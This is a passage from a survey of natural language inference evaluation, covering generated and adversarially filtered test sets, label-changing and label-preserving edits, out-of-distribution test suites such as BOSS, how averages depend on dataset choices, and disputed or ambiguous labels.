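Havaldar and colleagues built their dataset, INLI, from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms whose meanings people had already annotated. They used Google's Gemini-Pro to turn each entry into a premise with an implied hypothesis, then to edit that hypothesis into an explicit entailment, a neutral statement and a contradiction. Because all four hypotheses start from the same sentence, they are harder to tell apart by topic or style, and the researchers added a final paraphrase to remove other clues. They report hypothesis-only accuracy similar to that on other datasets.

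But INLI appears to have a clue that a hypothesis-only test would not detect. Havaldar and colleagues did not paraphrase the explicit entailments in the conversational half of the data. In one item, Alicia says "I could do with a stiff drink", and the explicit hypothesis is that Alicia could do with a stiff drink. A model that only matches words between the premise and the hypothesis would get such items right.

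The newest set, *SEA-NLI* (June 2026), combines generation with adversarial filtering. GPT-5.2 wrote items about eight Southeast Asian countries, such as the premise "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall" and the hypothesis that he bought bedding. The label is contradiction, because a Golden Pillow is a kind of durian. An item passed only if a word-counting classifier and an encoder model, DeBERTa-v3, both got it wrong. About 2% of 23,712 items passed the first round, and three rounds of rewriting added another 3%.

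Items that passed without rewriting became the normal set, and those that passed after rewriting became the hard set. Across 17 models, the average F1 score in English fell from 84.1% on the normal set to 70.9% on the hard set. GPT-5.4 was right in both English and the local language on 80% of all items and wrong in both on 9%. *SEA-NLI* attributes most errors to missing cultural knowledge, and adding a summary of the topic to the prompt helped. But the summary raised the score of Gemma 3 27B, a strong model, by less than two points on the hard set, so other causes must account for much of the difficulty.

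Some of it may come from the filter, which would have tended to select mislabelled items, as other filters based on model errors do. Native speakers later changed 8.9% of the labels. Hypothesis length also gives the hard set its own shortcut. A rule that labels the longest hypotheses as entailment and the shortest as neutral scores 54.0% on it, up from 39.0% on the normal set, partly because the hard set contains more entailments. Two Gemma models scored below 30% without the premise, but they had not trained on the dataset, so they could not have learned which cues in its hypotheses give away the label.

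Evidence from reading comprehension suggests that a test needs some deliberate source of difficulty. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two demanding datasets, DROP and CondaQA, without selecting for model errors. Researchers who compared the questions often preferred the generated ones because they followed the guidelines more closely, but the generated questions were also easier. On DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.3% on the human-written questions and 90.9% on the generated ones.

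On CondaQA, which tests negation, the ranking of models also changed. Of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B was the best at answering every question in a group of related human-written questions correctly, but the worst on the generated groups. Judging from the percentages, each version has only about 44 groups, so the reversal could be partly chance. The evidence that generated questions are easier on DROP is more convincing, because all five models scored at least 16 points higher on them.

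## Testing with small edits to existing items

WANLI's generated items share a reasoning pattern with their seeds, but their topic, wording and difficulty can all differ. Some test builders instead edit only a word or phrase in an existing item and compare a model's answers before and after, using the original as a control.

Some edits should change the label. The premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral. A model that still answers "entailment" has failed to account for the changed word.

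Other edits should not change the label. "A yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain" entails "A yellow dog is running outdoors", and the entailment still holds if "teenage" replaces "yellow" in both sentences. If a model's prediction changes, it was influenced by a word that is irrelevant to the inference.

Testing with small edits requires both edits that preserve the label and edits that change it. A model whose predictions never change when an item is edited would pass every label-preserving test on items it already labels correctly.

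### Revised SNLI items

Most of the one-word substitutions in Breaking NLI change the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected a broader set of label-changing edits in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to revise SNLI pairs so that a different label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers revised only the hypothesis in one task and only the premise in another. In each task they wrote one revision for each of the two other labels, so every original pair produced four new ones.

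Three other workers then judged each new pair. Kaushik and colleagues accepted the verdict when all three agreed and decided the other cases themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data, leaving 1,600 revised test pairs from 400 originals. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on different amounts of ordinary SNLI data.

| SNLI training pairs | Original items | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
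|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on 300 times as much data raised every score, but the gap between original items and items with revised premises grew from 33 to 36 points.

Revised premises are probably harder because the label changes while the hypothesis keeps its giveaway words. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI scored 69% on the original items but 15.4% on those with revised premises, far below chance. Each hypothesis appears twice among the revised items, once with each of the two labels it did not originally have. If the model guesses the original label, it gets both items wrong, and if it guesses another label, it gets one right. Its expected accuracy is therefore (1 − 0.69) ÷ 2, or 15.5%, almost exactly its actual score. No model that ignores the premise can exceed 50% on these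 items, and BERT's best score was only four points above that limit.

Later models did much better. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023), the best fine-tuned model scored 82.9% on the revised SNLI items, 9.2 points below its in-distribution score, compared with a gap of 26 points for BERT.

### Scoring groups of items

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a stricter way to score models on such edits. A contrast set is a group of items made by slightly editing one test item, usually so that the label changes. *Contrast-set consistency* is the share of these sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original.

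This share can be far below item accuracy. If a model gets 90% of items right and its errors are independent, it has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of getting all four items in a group right. Consistency is 90% if the errors fill whole groups and 60% if no group contains more than one error. With independent errors, the same model would fully solve 81% of groups of two but only 12% of groups of twenty, so consistency figures are comparable only when the groups are of similar size.

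Consistency is a good test for shortcuts. A model that relies only on features the edit leaves unchanged gives the same answer to every item in the group, so it can't get them all right when the labels differ.

Gardner and colleagues had researchers edit items from ten datasets, none of them for NLI. On the yes/no questions in BoolQ, a RoBERTa model scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the edited questions, with a consistency of 59.0%. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that colleagues had edited. They scored about the same on the edited and original items in three datasets and 7 points lower on the edited items in the fourth, so the edits had not simply made the items harder for people.

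Kaushik and colleagues reported only the accuracy on individual items for the revised SNLI pairs. The BERT model trained on 500,000 pairs would get all five items in a group right about 15% of the time if its errors were independent. The true figure can't exceed 54%, the model's accuracy on revised premises.

Gupta and colleagues measured consistency for Flan-T5-11B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, using a prompt with an instruction and eight solved examples. They reported results on nine datasets, none of which tests NLI: IMDb (film reviews), MATRES (the order of events), PERSPECTRUM (whether an argument supports a claim), and six question-answering sets (DROP, Quoref, ROPES, BoolQ, MC-TACO and CondaQA).

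The model's consistency was well below its accuracy on the original items. It was low on every dataset except IMDb, even though the model's training had included data from eight of the nine datasets. The model was much more consistent than the 2020 models on four datasets, but not on BoolQ or DROP, despite its higher standard scores there. Asking it to write out its reasoning first didn't improve consistency on any dataset.

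Newer models can be inconsistent too. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), small edits to logic questions changed individual answers but barely changed overall accuracy. This can happen when answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025, gave highly consistent answers on a simpler set of deduction problems but changed some answers on AR-LSAT, a harder set.

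### MERGE

*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) builds an NLI test entirely from label-preserving edits to items in SNLI's test set. Each edit replaces a noun, verb or adjective that appears in both the premise and the hypothesis, using the same new word in both. This preserves the sentence structure and the number of shared words, and should also preserve the reasoning.

The new words come from masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in a hidden word. To keep the sentences plausible, a replacement had to meet four conditions:

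- It is the same part of speech as the original word.
- A masked language model rates it as more probable than the original word in that position.
- It passes these checks in both the premise and the hypothesis.
- It doesn't already occur in either sentence.

Two of the researchers rated samples of the variants for plausibility and for whether the label was still correct. They dropped all suggestions from one model, BART, because too many were poor. In a final sample of 100 variants, 91 were plausible and correctly labelled.

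The finished test has 2,222 seed items. For each seed, Zgreabăn and colleagues drew 20 variants at random. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the scores. They scored models on individual variants and also counted the seeds for which a model got at least 18 of the 20 variants right. They allowed two errors because about one variant in ten was flawed.

They tested 13 fine-tuned models, eight trained only on SNLI and five trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI. The table shows five of the 13.

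| Model | Original seeds | Single variants | Seeds with at least 18 of 20 variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, largest version | 92.2% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 large | 91.9% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| BERT base | 89.6% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 90.9% | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| OPT 1.3B | 90.5% | 89.1% | 81.9% |

Accuracy on single variants was never more than 1.4 points below accuracy on the seeds. Under the 18-of-20 rule, scores were 4.3 to 8.6 points lower than on the seeds, and under stricter rules they fell by up to about 20 points. Zgreabăn and colleagues had to lower the requirement to 47% to 59% of the variants for the group score to match the seed score. They found similar thresholds in a later version of the study, which added MultiNLI items and two prompted language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

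Their conclusion that the models generalise poorly even under these easy conditions seems too strong. The models get about nine in ten variants right, so a matching threshold near half doesn't mean that they fail on half the variants. If ALBERT's errors were independent, only about 74% of seeds would pass the 18-of-20 rule, but 87% did, so its errors are concentrated on certain seeds. When the models got the original seed right, they passed the 18-of-20 rule about 93% of the time. Some of the remaining failures may come from flawed variants, because a seed can easily have more than two flawed ones.

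It is unclear which word class is hardest for models. On SNLI, replacing adjectives hurt performance most under lenient rules, replacing nouns hurt most under strict ones, and replacing verbs hurt least. Under the 18-of-20 rule, only the difference between nouns and verbs was statistically significant. That difference disappeared when Zgreabăn and colleagues compared word classes within the same seeds, though only 202 seeds had both a noun and a verb. In the later version, verbs were the hardest class overall for ALBERT.

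### Why an easier test can isolate generalisation

A model can fail an ANLI item for many reasons. The premise may be long, the label may be disputed, the item may require an outside fact, or the item's writer may have found a weakness in a related model. If the model couldn't have made the inference in any wording, the failure may have little to do with generalisation.

MERGE removes most of these explanations. If a model gets a seed right and a sound variant wrong, the new word must have caused the change, because nothing else differs. MERGE doesn't select variants for fooling a model, so its selection doesn't concentrate wrong labels or penalise one family of models. Zgreabăn and colleagues also checked whether BERT did better on variants BERT had suggested, and found no such advantage for the models they compared.

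The edits in MERGE leave known shortcuts in place by design. Earlier edits often changed how many words the premise and hypothesis shared, so a model's score could drop because the edit broke a word-overlap shortcut. MERGE keeps the overlap the same, so a drop in score needs another explanation.

However, a model can get a high score by using those shortcuts. When Zgreabăn and colleagues scrambled the letters of the replacement words, models did best on these nonsense variants under the strictest rules, possibly because they were matching the repeated string without using its meaning. MERGE therefore measures how stable a model's answers are, and label-changing edits are still needed to test whether the model responds to the words that determine the label.

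Large language models are also sensitive to wording on other tasks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that word changes meant to preserve meaning significantly lowered the scores of 22 of 23 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

### Edits that change too much

An automatic replacement can pass every filter and still spoil an item. MERGE turned a man "shooting champagne in the air" into one "wearing champagne in the air". Another replacement produced the hypothesis "The short player is tall", which changed the label from neutral to contradiction.

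Label-preserving edits also copy any mistake in the original label. For 31 seeds, every model got every variant wrong, and Zgreabăn and colleagues judged that only 29% of those seeds had correct labels. In one mislabelled seed, the premise says that a man pushing boxes bends over to pick up a pear, and the hypothesis says that a *happy* man is picking up a pear. SNLI labels this as entailment, although the premise doesn't mention the man's mood.

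Edits are much more likely to change the correct label when a program keeps editing an item until a model changes its answer. Gupta and colleagues ran five such programs on MultiNLI items and used GPT-4 to judge the results. For three of the programs, about 40% of the edits had changed the correct label, and for a fourth the share was even higher. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4's judgements had an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. A good model should change its answer when the correct label changes, so a program that searches for changed answers will tend to find edits that altered the meaning.

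Using a language model to check the edits may not solve this. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of edited reviews and other texts, two language models judged whether each edit had changed only what it was supposed to. Their agreement ranged from almost none to moderate (kappa 0.06 to 0.55). The stricter model often flagged synonym swaps as making the text less fluent or changing the attribute under study.

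Human edits can also leave an item with a doubtful label. In one revised SNLI premise, a woman "cutting something with scissors" becomes a woman "reading something about scissors". The hypothesis is that a woman uses a tool, and the new label is contradiction. But she could be using a tool while she reads, so neutral is at least as defensible.

### Editors' habits

People who edit items tend to favor certain words, as do people who write them. Kaushik and colleagues counted the words that editors inserted. "No" was among the ten most common in hypotheses edited to change the label from entailment to contradiction, and "tall" was among the ten most common in premises edited to change it from entailment to neutral. Gururangan and colleagues had found similar patterns in the original SNLI hypotheses.

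Huang, Liu and Bowman found more signs of this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). The revised training set had about 30% fewer distinct four-word sequences than an equally large sample of ordinary SNLI, which is expected when editors change as little as possible. A RoBERTa model trained on the revised set also did worse on the negation stress test than one trained on the originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

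The habits don't seem strong enough to ruin the revised items as a test. BERT could not reliably tell revised pairs from originals, and a hypothesis-only model trained on the revised pairs scored 34.2% on them, no better than always giving the most frequent label. But that model was a small recurrent network, and half of its training pairs repeated the same hypotheses with conflicting labels. A stronger model trained only on the rewritten hypotheses would be a better check.

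Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators make the edits, because they know what it should test, and that they do so without looking at a model's answers. Not seeing the answers keeps them from tailoring the items to one model's quirks, but a small group of experts can have its own editing habits.

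## Assembling test suites from other datasets

To test how a model trained on photo captions performs on text such as contracts or science textbooks, researchers run the same trained model on a set of existing datasets, including some that other teams built for different tasks. Small edits don't test this, because they only show whether a model's answers hold up when a familiar sentence changes slightly.

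The labels must mean the same as in the training set, as in any fair OOD test. The datasets also must not overlap, which needs checking because NLI datasets often reuse each other's data. DocNLI, which has document-length premises, contains part of ANLI, so *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed those items when comparing the two. For the same reason, FEVER isn't an OOD test for the ANLI models that were trained on it.

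### Turning other tasks into premises and hypotheses

Converting another task to NLI requires deciding what serves as the premise and the hypothesis, and which NLI label each original answer becomes.

| Dataset | Original material | Premise | Hypothesis | Where the label's meaning can shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-NLI | Fact checking | Sentences from Wikipedia | A claim | "Neutral" depends on which evidence the converter supplies |
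| SciTail | Science exam questions | A retrieved sentence | A question and its answer, as a statement | A true statement can be neutral |
| ContractNLI | Contracts | A whole contract | One of a fixed set of statements | "Neutral" means that the contract doesn't mention it |
| INLI | Indirect answers and social norms | A short scene or conversation | What the scene implies | "Entailment" includes readings that other datasets might call neutral |
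| COPA-NLI | Questions about cause and effect | An event | A comparison of two causes or effects | "Entailment" means "more plausible" |

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) converts Balanced-COPA, a set of questions about which of two choices is the more likely cause or effect of an event, into COPA-NLI. In one question, the event is that someone packaged an item in bubble wrap, and the possible causes are "It was fragile" and "It was small".

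The obvious conversion would use the event as the premise and "It was fragile" as the hypothesis. But people also wrap sturdy things in bubble wrap, so many annotators would label that pair neutral. The original answer only establishes that fragility is a better explanation than smallness. Stacey and colleagues therefore put the comparison into the hypothesis:

1. They insert the choices into the template "[choice 1]" is a more likely cause of this than "[choice 2]". With "It was fragile" in first place, the label is entailment.
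2. They swap the two choices and change the label to non-entailment.
3. For questions about effects, they replace "cause" with "effect".

The resulting test is balanced, so a model that gives every item the same label scores 50%. However, "entailment" now depends on general knowledge about packaging, since the premise gives no reason for the bubble wrap. A model trained on SNLI may have learned to answer "neutral" when the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. If it answers "neutral" to both versions of an item, it gets one right, because neutral counts as non-entailment.

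Three encoder models fine-tuned on all of SNLI scored between 50.9% and 51.4%. They may have been guessing, or they may have applied SNLI's rule consistently, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Counting how often a model gets both versions of an item right would help, because a model that always gives the same answer never gets both right, while one that guesses does about a quarter of the time. The task is feasible, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored 92.3% without fine-tuning.

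A model can mislabel SciTail examples by relying on what it knows instead of the premise. In one example, the premise is an instruction for students to estimate the pH of seven substances, and the hypothesis is that a pH above 7 indicates a base. The hypothesis is true, but the premise doesn't support it, so the label is neutral. SciTail has no contradiction label, so anyone testing a three-label model must decide how to score predictions of "contradiction".

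FEVER's claims are about the real world, so it is clear whether a claim and its premise describe the same thing. A claim that *Savages* was exclusively a German film contradicts a premise that introduces it as an American thriller. Claims that the fact checkers could neither support nor refute are harder to convert, because they have no decisive evidence to use as a premise and some other text has to be found. The item would be easy if that text were about an unrelated film, and hard if it were about the right film but omitted the crucial detail.

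INLI labels implied hypotheses as entailment, which moves the boundary between entailment and neutral. In one premise, whispers follow Mrs. Lopez down the street as she drops an empty chip bag on her overgrown lawn. The implied hypothesis is that her neighbours dislike how she neglects her property. Most readers would infer this, but an annotator working from SNLI's instructions could reasonably choose neutral.

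ContractNLI is difficult mostly because its premises are long. Its test premises average 1,709 words, compared with 19 for MultiNLI, so a model has to find the relevant clause before it can draw any inference.

### The BOSS protocol

Yuan and colleagues wanted a more systematic way to choose datasets. They surveyed earlier work and found that researchers had mostly picked popular datasets, some of which hardly differed from the training data. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks and has one training dataset and three OOD tests for each.

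"Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP" considered eight NLI datasets and chose MultiNLI for training. The training set had to be large and varied. It also needed all three labels, because a model trained only on entailment and non-entailment doesn't learn to tell neutral from contradiction. The paper preferred MultiNLI to SNLI because MultiNLI covers more genres.

They then measured how far each of the other datasets was from MultiNLI. SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processed every premise. They averaged the results for each dataset and compared the averages:

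c(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ e(xᵢ)

similarity(A, B) = 100 × [c(A) · c(B)] / (‖c(A)‖ ‖c(B)‖)

Here e(xᵢ) is SimCSE's list of numbers for premise xᵢ, n is the number of premises in the dataset D, and c(D) is the average of these lists. The similarity is 100 if two averages point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. One version of SimCSE was trained on NLI data, which could have biased the comparison, so Yuan and colleagues used a version that wasn't.

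Finally, they fine-tuned T5-large, a 2019 language model from Google, on MultiNLI and tested it on every candidate. It scored 89.4% on MultiNLI.

| Candidate | Source of premises | Similarity to MultiNLI | T5-large's accuracy | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | 47.4 | 87.3% | No |
| BioNLI | Biomedical abstracts | 2.3 | 77.6% | No |
| DocNLI | News and Wikipedia | 34.9 | 75.7% | No |
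| CommitmentBank | News, British texts, telephone calls | 68.1 | 63.4% | No |
| WANLI | Written by GPT-3 | 85.2 | 63.3% | Yes |
| ContractNLI | Contracts | 3.6 | 37.1% | Yes |
| ANLI | Mostly Wikipedia | 16.3 | 36.2% | Yes |

The protocol favours datasets that are unlike MultiNLI and cause a large drop in performance. ANLI and ContractNLI fit both criteria, with drops of 53 and 52 points. WANLI causes a drop of 26 points but is the candidate most similar to MultiNLI. Yuan and colleagues kept it because the similarity is understandable, given that its items derive from MultiNLI. They excluded CommitmentBank for being too similar, although it is less similar than WANLI and T5-large did as badly on it as on WANLI. Its small size, only about 300 items, would have been a better reason to exclude it.

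WANLI also shows a weakness in the distance measure. The SimCSE embeddings cover only the premises, and averaging them mainly captures what a dataset is about. WANLI's premises resemble MultiNLI's, but its items were chosen for harder inferences, a difference the measure can't detect. Similarity is a poor guide to accuracy in the table. T5-large did better on BioNLI, the least similar candidate, than on WANLI, the most similar, though this comparison is rough because BioNLI has only two labels and is therefore easier to guess.

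The drops also need to be compared with a baseline. Yuan and colleagues tested a larger version of the model, T5-3B, before fine-tuning. It scored 37.16% on WANLI, exactly the share of entailments in that test set (1,858 of 5,000), so it was almost certainly answering "entailment" every time. It scored 46.29% on ContractNLI, which is therefore probably the share of entailments there. If so, the fine-tuned T5-large's 37.1% on ContractNLI is nine points worse than answering "entailment" every time. Such a result suggests a problem with the format or length of the contracts, and is weak evidence of how well the model draws inferences from legal language.

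GLUE-X, another benchmark from 2023, takes models trained on MultiNLI and tests them on MultiNLI's unseen genres, on SNLI and on SICK. Yuan and colleagues object that it selects datasets by popularity, without a consistent protocol. The unseen genres and SNLI are very mild tests. Even ESIM lost almost nothing on the unseen genres, and T5-large lost only two points on SNLI. SICK may be harder for the wrong reason, since its labels don't seem to mean quite the same as MultiNLI's.

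BOSS has the opposite bias. Yuan and colleagues favoured datasets on which T5-large did badly, so the average drop on BOSS can't estimate a model's drop on a typical new dataset and is closer to a worst case for T5-large.

### Which pairs are still hard?

Test sets that were once hard may have since become easy. Gupta and colleagues recorded the training and test datasets used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022. They kept 13 training datasets that appeared in at least four papers, which left 101 pairs of training and test data across several language tasks. They then fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on each training dataset.

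For 14 pairs, at least one of the 19 models scored above 90% on the in-distribution test and lost no more than three points on the OOD test. Several of these pairs were for sentiment classification, such as film reviews for training and product reviews for testing. In another, T5-11B was trained on MultiNLI and scored 91.5% on its test set and 90.2% on SNLI. Gupta and colleagues advise against using these pairs for further research on robustness. The criterion is generous because only one model has to meet it, but there is little left to learn about robustness from a pair that a good model already handles.

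They suggest Dialogue NLI, which draws on conversations, as a harder test for models trained on MultiNLI. GPT-2 had the smallest drop on it, 15 points, partly because it started from only 81.7% on MultiNLI.

Challenge sets gave more mixed results. The table shows the best accuracy among models that scored at least 85% on their own in-distribution test.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy | Difference from the same model's in-distribution score |
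|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | +6.8 |
| Breaking NLI | 97.9% | +6.7 |
| MultiNLI, hard part (training genres) | 88.4% | −3.0 |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5% | −6.6 |
| Stress tests, negation (training genres) | 76.8% | −14.4 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | −21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | −21.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0% | −26.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5% | −38.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6% | −42.5 |

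Gupta and colleagues also give 98.9% as the best overall HANS score, which can't be right. The three parts of HANS are the same size, so a model's overall score is the average of its scores on the parts, and the overall scores reported in their appendix match this average. The appendix gives the best scores on the parts as 98.95%, 71.17% and 70.26%, from three different models. Even a model that matched all three would average only 80.1%. The appendix has no overall score for these three models, and the 98.9% was probably copied from the lexical overlap result.

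The ANLI results are now dated. Stacey and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash three solved examples with written reasoning. It scored 79.7%, 71.5% and 67.1% on ANLI's three rounds, though it may have seen some of the items in training.

### A cut-off set by one of the tested models

Stacey and colleagues built a suite of 11 OOD tests for models trained on SNLI and divided it by difficulty. Their baseline was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI items. They called the tests on which it scored below 70% "Challenge-OOD" and the others "Standard-OOD".

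| Test | Group | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | Challenge | 66.0% | 79.7% |
| ANLI round 2 | Challenge | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| ANLI round 3 | Challenge | 55.4% | 67.1% |
| COPA-NLI | Challenge | 56.2% | 92.3% |
| INLI, implied entailments | Challenge | 61.4% | 85.1% |
| WANLI | Challenge | 60.6% | 65.4% |
| MultiNLI, training genres | Standard | 86.9% | 83.2% |
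| MultiNLI, unseen genres | Standard | 87.2% | 82.5% |
| FEVER-NLI | Standard | 71.2% | 72.9% |
| SciTail | Standard | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| INLI, all other items | Standard | 80.2% | 84.6% |

The groups are less arbitrary than the method might suggest, because no test falls between 66.0% and 71.2%, and any cut-off in that range would produce the same groups. Stacey and colleagues also note that the datasets in the Challenge group were either designed to be hard or derived from difficult training items.

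Still, a cut-off based on one model's scores biases comparisons with that model, because its own weaknesses determine which datasets count as hard. Suppose that models A and B are equally good overall, but A scores 66% on one dataset and 74% on another, while B's scores are the other way round. If datasets count as "hard" when A scores below 70% and "standard" otherwise, B appears to be eight points better on hard data and eight points worse on standard data. If the cut-off is applied to B's scores instead, the result is reversed.

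The effect is weaker than ANLI's penalty for the adversary model, because the cut-off selects whole datasets instead of single errors. It also doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lower Challenge scores. GPT-4o-mini, whose scores set the cut-off, averaged 20 points lower on the Challenge group than on the Standard group, but Command R, a Cohere model that Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned on the same amount of data, averaged 23 points lower.

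However, the labels don't transfer well to every model. For Gemini without fine-tuning, the two groups' averages differ by only 2.3 points, and COPA-NLI, a "Challenge" test, was the easiest of the 11. Gemini scored below the cut-off only on ANLI round 3 and WANLI. The three encoder models all scored below 70% on FEVER-NLI, so using any of their scores to assign the labels would have moved it into the Challenge group.

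Training choices also affect scores. When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 20,000 items instead of 10,000, its SciTail score fell to 69.7%, just below the cut-off.

Splitting INLI also affected how its examples were grouped. If its four kinds of hypothesis are equally common, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the whole dataset would be about 75%, and the whole dataset would have been in the "Standard" group. The implied part contains only entailments, so a program that always answers "entailment" would score 100% on it. A low score there may mean that a model has missed the implication, or just that it has learned a strict definition of entailment from SNLI.

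A safer approach is to group datasets by construction method before running any model. Researchers who prefer an empirical cut-off can set it using models excluded from the comparison.

### What goes into the average

A model's average score across datasets depends heavily on which datasets are included. T5-large averages 45.5% on the three BOSS tests, a drop of 44 points from MultiNLI. If Yuan and colleagues had chosen SNLI, BioNLI and DocNLI from the same list of candidates, the model would have averaged 80.2%, a drop of nine points.

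Counting a dataset more than once can change which model ranks first. Stacey and colleagues treat each of ANLI's three rounds as a separate test, so ANLI makes up half of their Challenge average. BOSS merges the rounds into one test. The table compares two of the models that Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI items.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Command R |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, average of three rounds | 59.8% | 57.4% |
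| COPA-NLI | 56.2% | 56.6% |
| INLI, implied entailments | 61.4% | 66.8% |
| WANLI | 60.6% | 61.2% |
| Average, counting ANLI three times | **59.6%** | 59.5% |
| Average, counting ANLI once | 59.5% | **60.5%** |

GPT-4o-mini leads Command R by 0.1 points when ANLI's three rounds count as separate datasets, but Command R leads by one point when they count as a single dataset. Either choice is defensible, since the rounds have different adversaries and premises but share a collection method and many of the same difficulties.

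Moving a dataset from one group to another can raise the averages of both. Stacey and colleagues recalculated their averages from the same model answers, with FEVER-NLI moved from the Standard group to the Challenge group. GPT-4o-mini's Challenge average rose from 59.6% to 61.3% and its Standard average from 79.6% to 81.7%, because its FEVER-NLI score of 71.2% was below its original Standard average and above its original Challenge average.

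## Checking the labels and the human ceiling

Every score so far was calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct. That assumption is riskier for hard items, because searching for items that models get wrong also turns up items with wrong or debatable labels.

Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, show that this would happen even with an ideal model. Suppose a model predicts exactly how readers will label each item, and gives two labels 50% each when readers split evenly. Its expected loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) on an item x is then

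H = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x)

where p(y|x) is the share of readers who choose label y. H is the entropy of the readers' labels, which is zero when they all agree and highest when they choose the three labels equally often. Anyone searching for this model's worst items would therefore find the ones readers disagree about most, although the model has no fault to expose.

Real models show a similar pattern. Zgreabăn and colleagues looked at the 30 SNLI and MultiNLI items that every model in their study got wrong, and 66% had high label variation. In one item, the premise is that a man and a woman are signing copies of books, and the hypothesis is that they are signing "their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote. But the premise doesn't establish that the book is their latest, or even a novel.

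### Wrong, ambiguous or disputed

A label is wrong if no careful reader would defend it. An item is ambiguous if its text can be read in two ways that lead to different labels, and a single reader can often see both. An item is disputed if readers understand the text the same way but disagree about what follows from it.

In one WANLI item, the premise is that violent crime in the United States "has dropped by almost half since 1991", and the hypothesis is "The rate of violent crime has not dropped by half since 1991". One reviewer chose entailment and the other chose contradiction. If "half" means exactly 50%, a drop of almost half, such as 49%, is too small, so the premise entails the hypothesis. If "half" means roughly half, the premise contradicts the hypothesis. The item is ambiguous, but labeling it neutral as a compromise would be wrong under either reading.

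In another WANLI example, the premise is that a city was rebuilt as a result of a disaster and is now one of the most beautiful in the world. The hypothesis is "A disaster made the city better". The reviewers split between entailment and neutral. The sentences are clear enough, but readers can disagree about whether an indirect consequence of the disaster counts.

Rewriting an item can help show whether it is ambiguous or disputed. When Liu, Wu and colleagues gave annotators ambiguous items from AmbiEnt, agreement was very low (kappa 0.12), but it rose to 0.67 on versions that spelled out one reading. On average, 93.7% of annotators accepted all the intended readings as plausible. But they also accepted a distractor reading 46.7% of the time, so the rise in agreement is the better evidence that ambiguity had caused most of the disagreement.

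### A hundred labels per item

Five labels per item are too few to show how opinion is divided. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI development items. They chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so their dataset, ChaosNLI, doesn't represent either corpus as a whole.

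They also collected another 100 labels from different workers for 200 items from each corpus, to see how well one crowd's majority predicts another's.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Items with 100 new labels | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| New majority differs from original label | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| The same changes as a share of the full development set | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Second crowd's majority matches original label | 77.5% | 66% |
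| Second crowd's majority matches first crowd's | 94% | 86% |
| RoBERTa's accuracy on original labels | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| RoBERTa's accuracy on new majority labels | 78.7% | 63.5% |

Some of the original labels look like mistakes. In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. Other items have no clear answer. For example, workers split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral on whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

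On MultiNLI, two crowds of 100 people each disagreed about the majority label for 14% of the items, which puts a practical limit on any model's accuracy on these items. RoBERTa matched MultiNLI's original labels about as often as the second crowd did, but it matched the first crowd's majority label far less often than the second crowd did. RoBERTa had trained on MultiNLI, so it may have learned the original workers' labeling habits.

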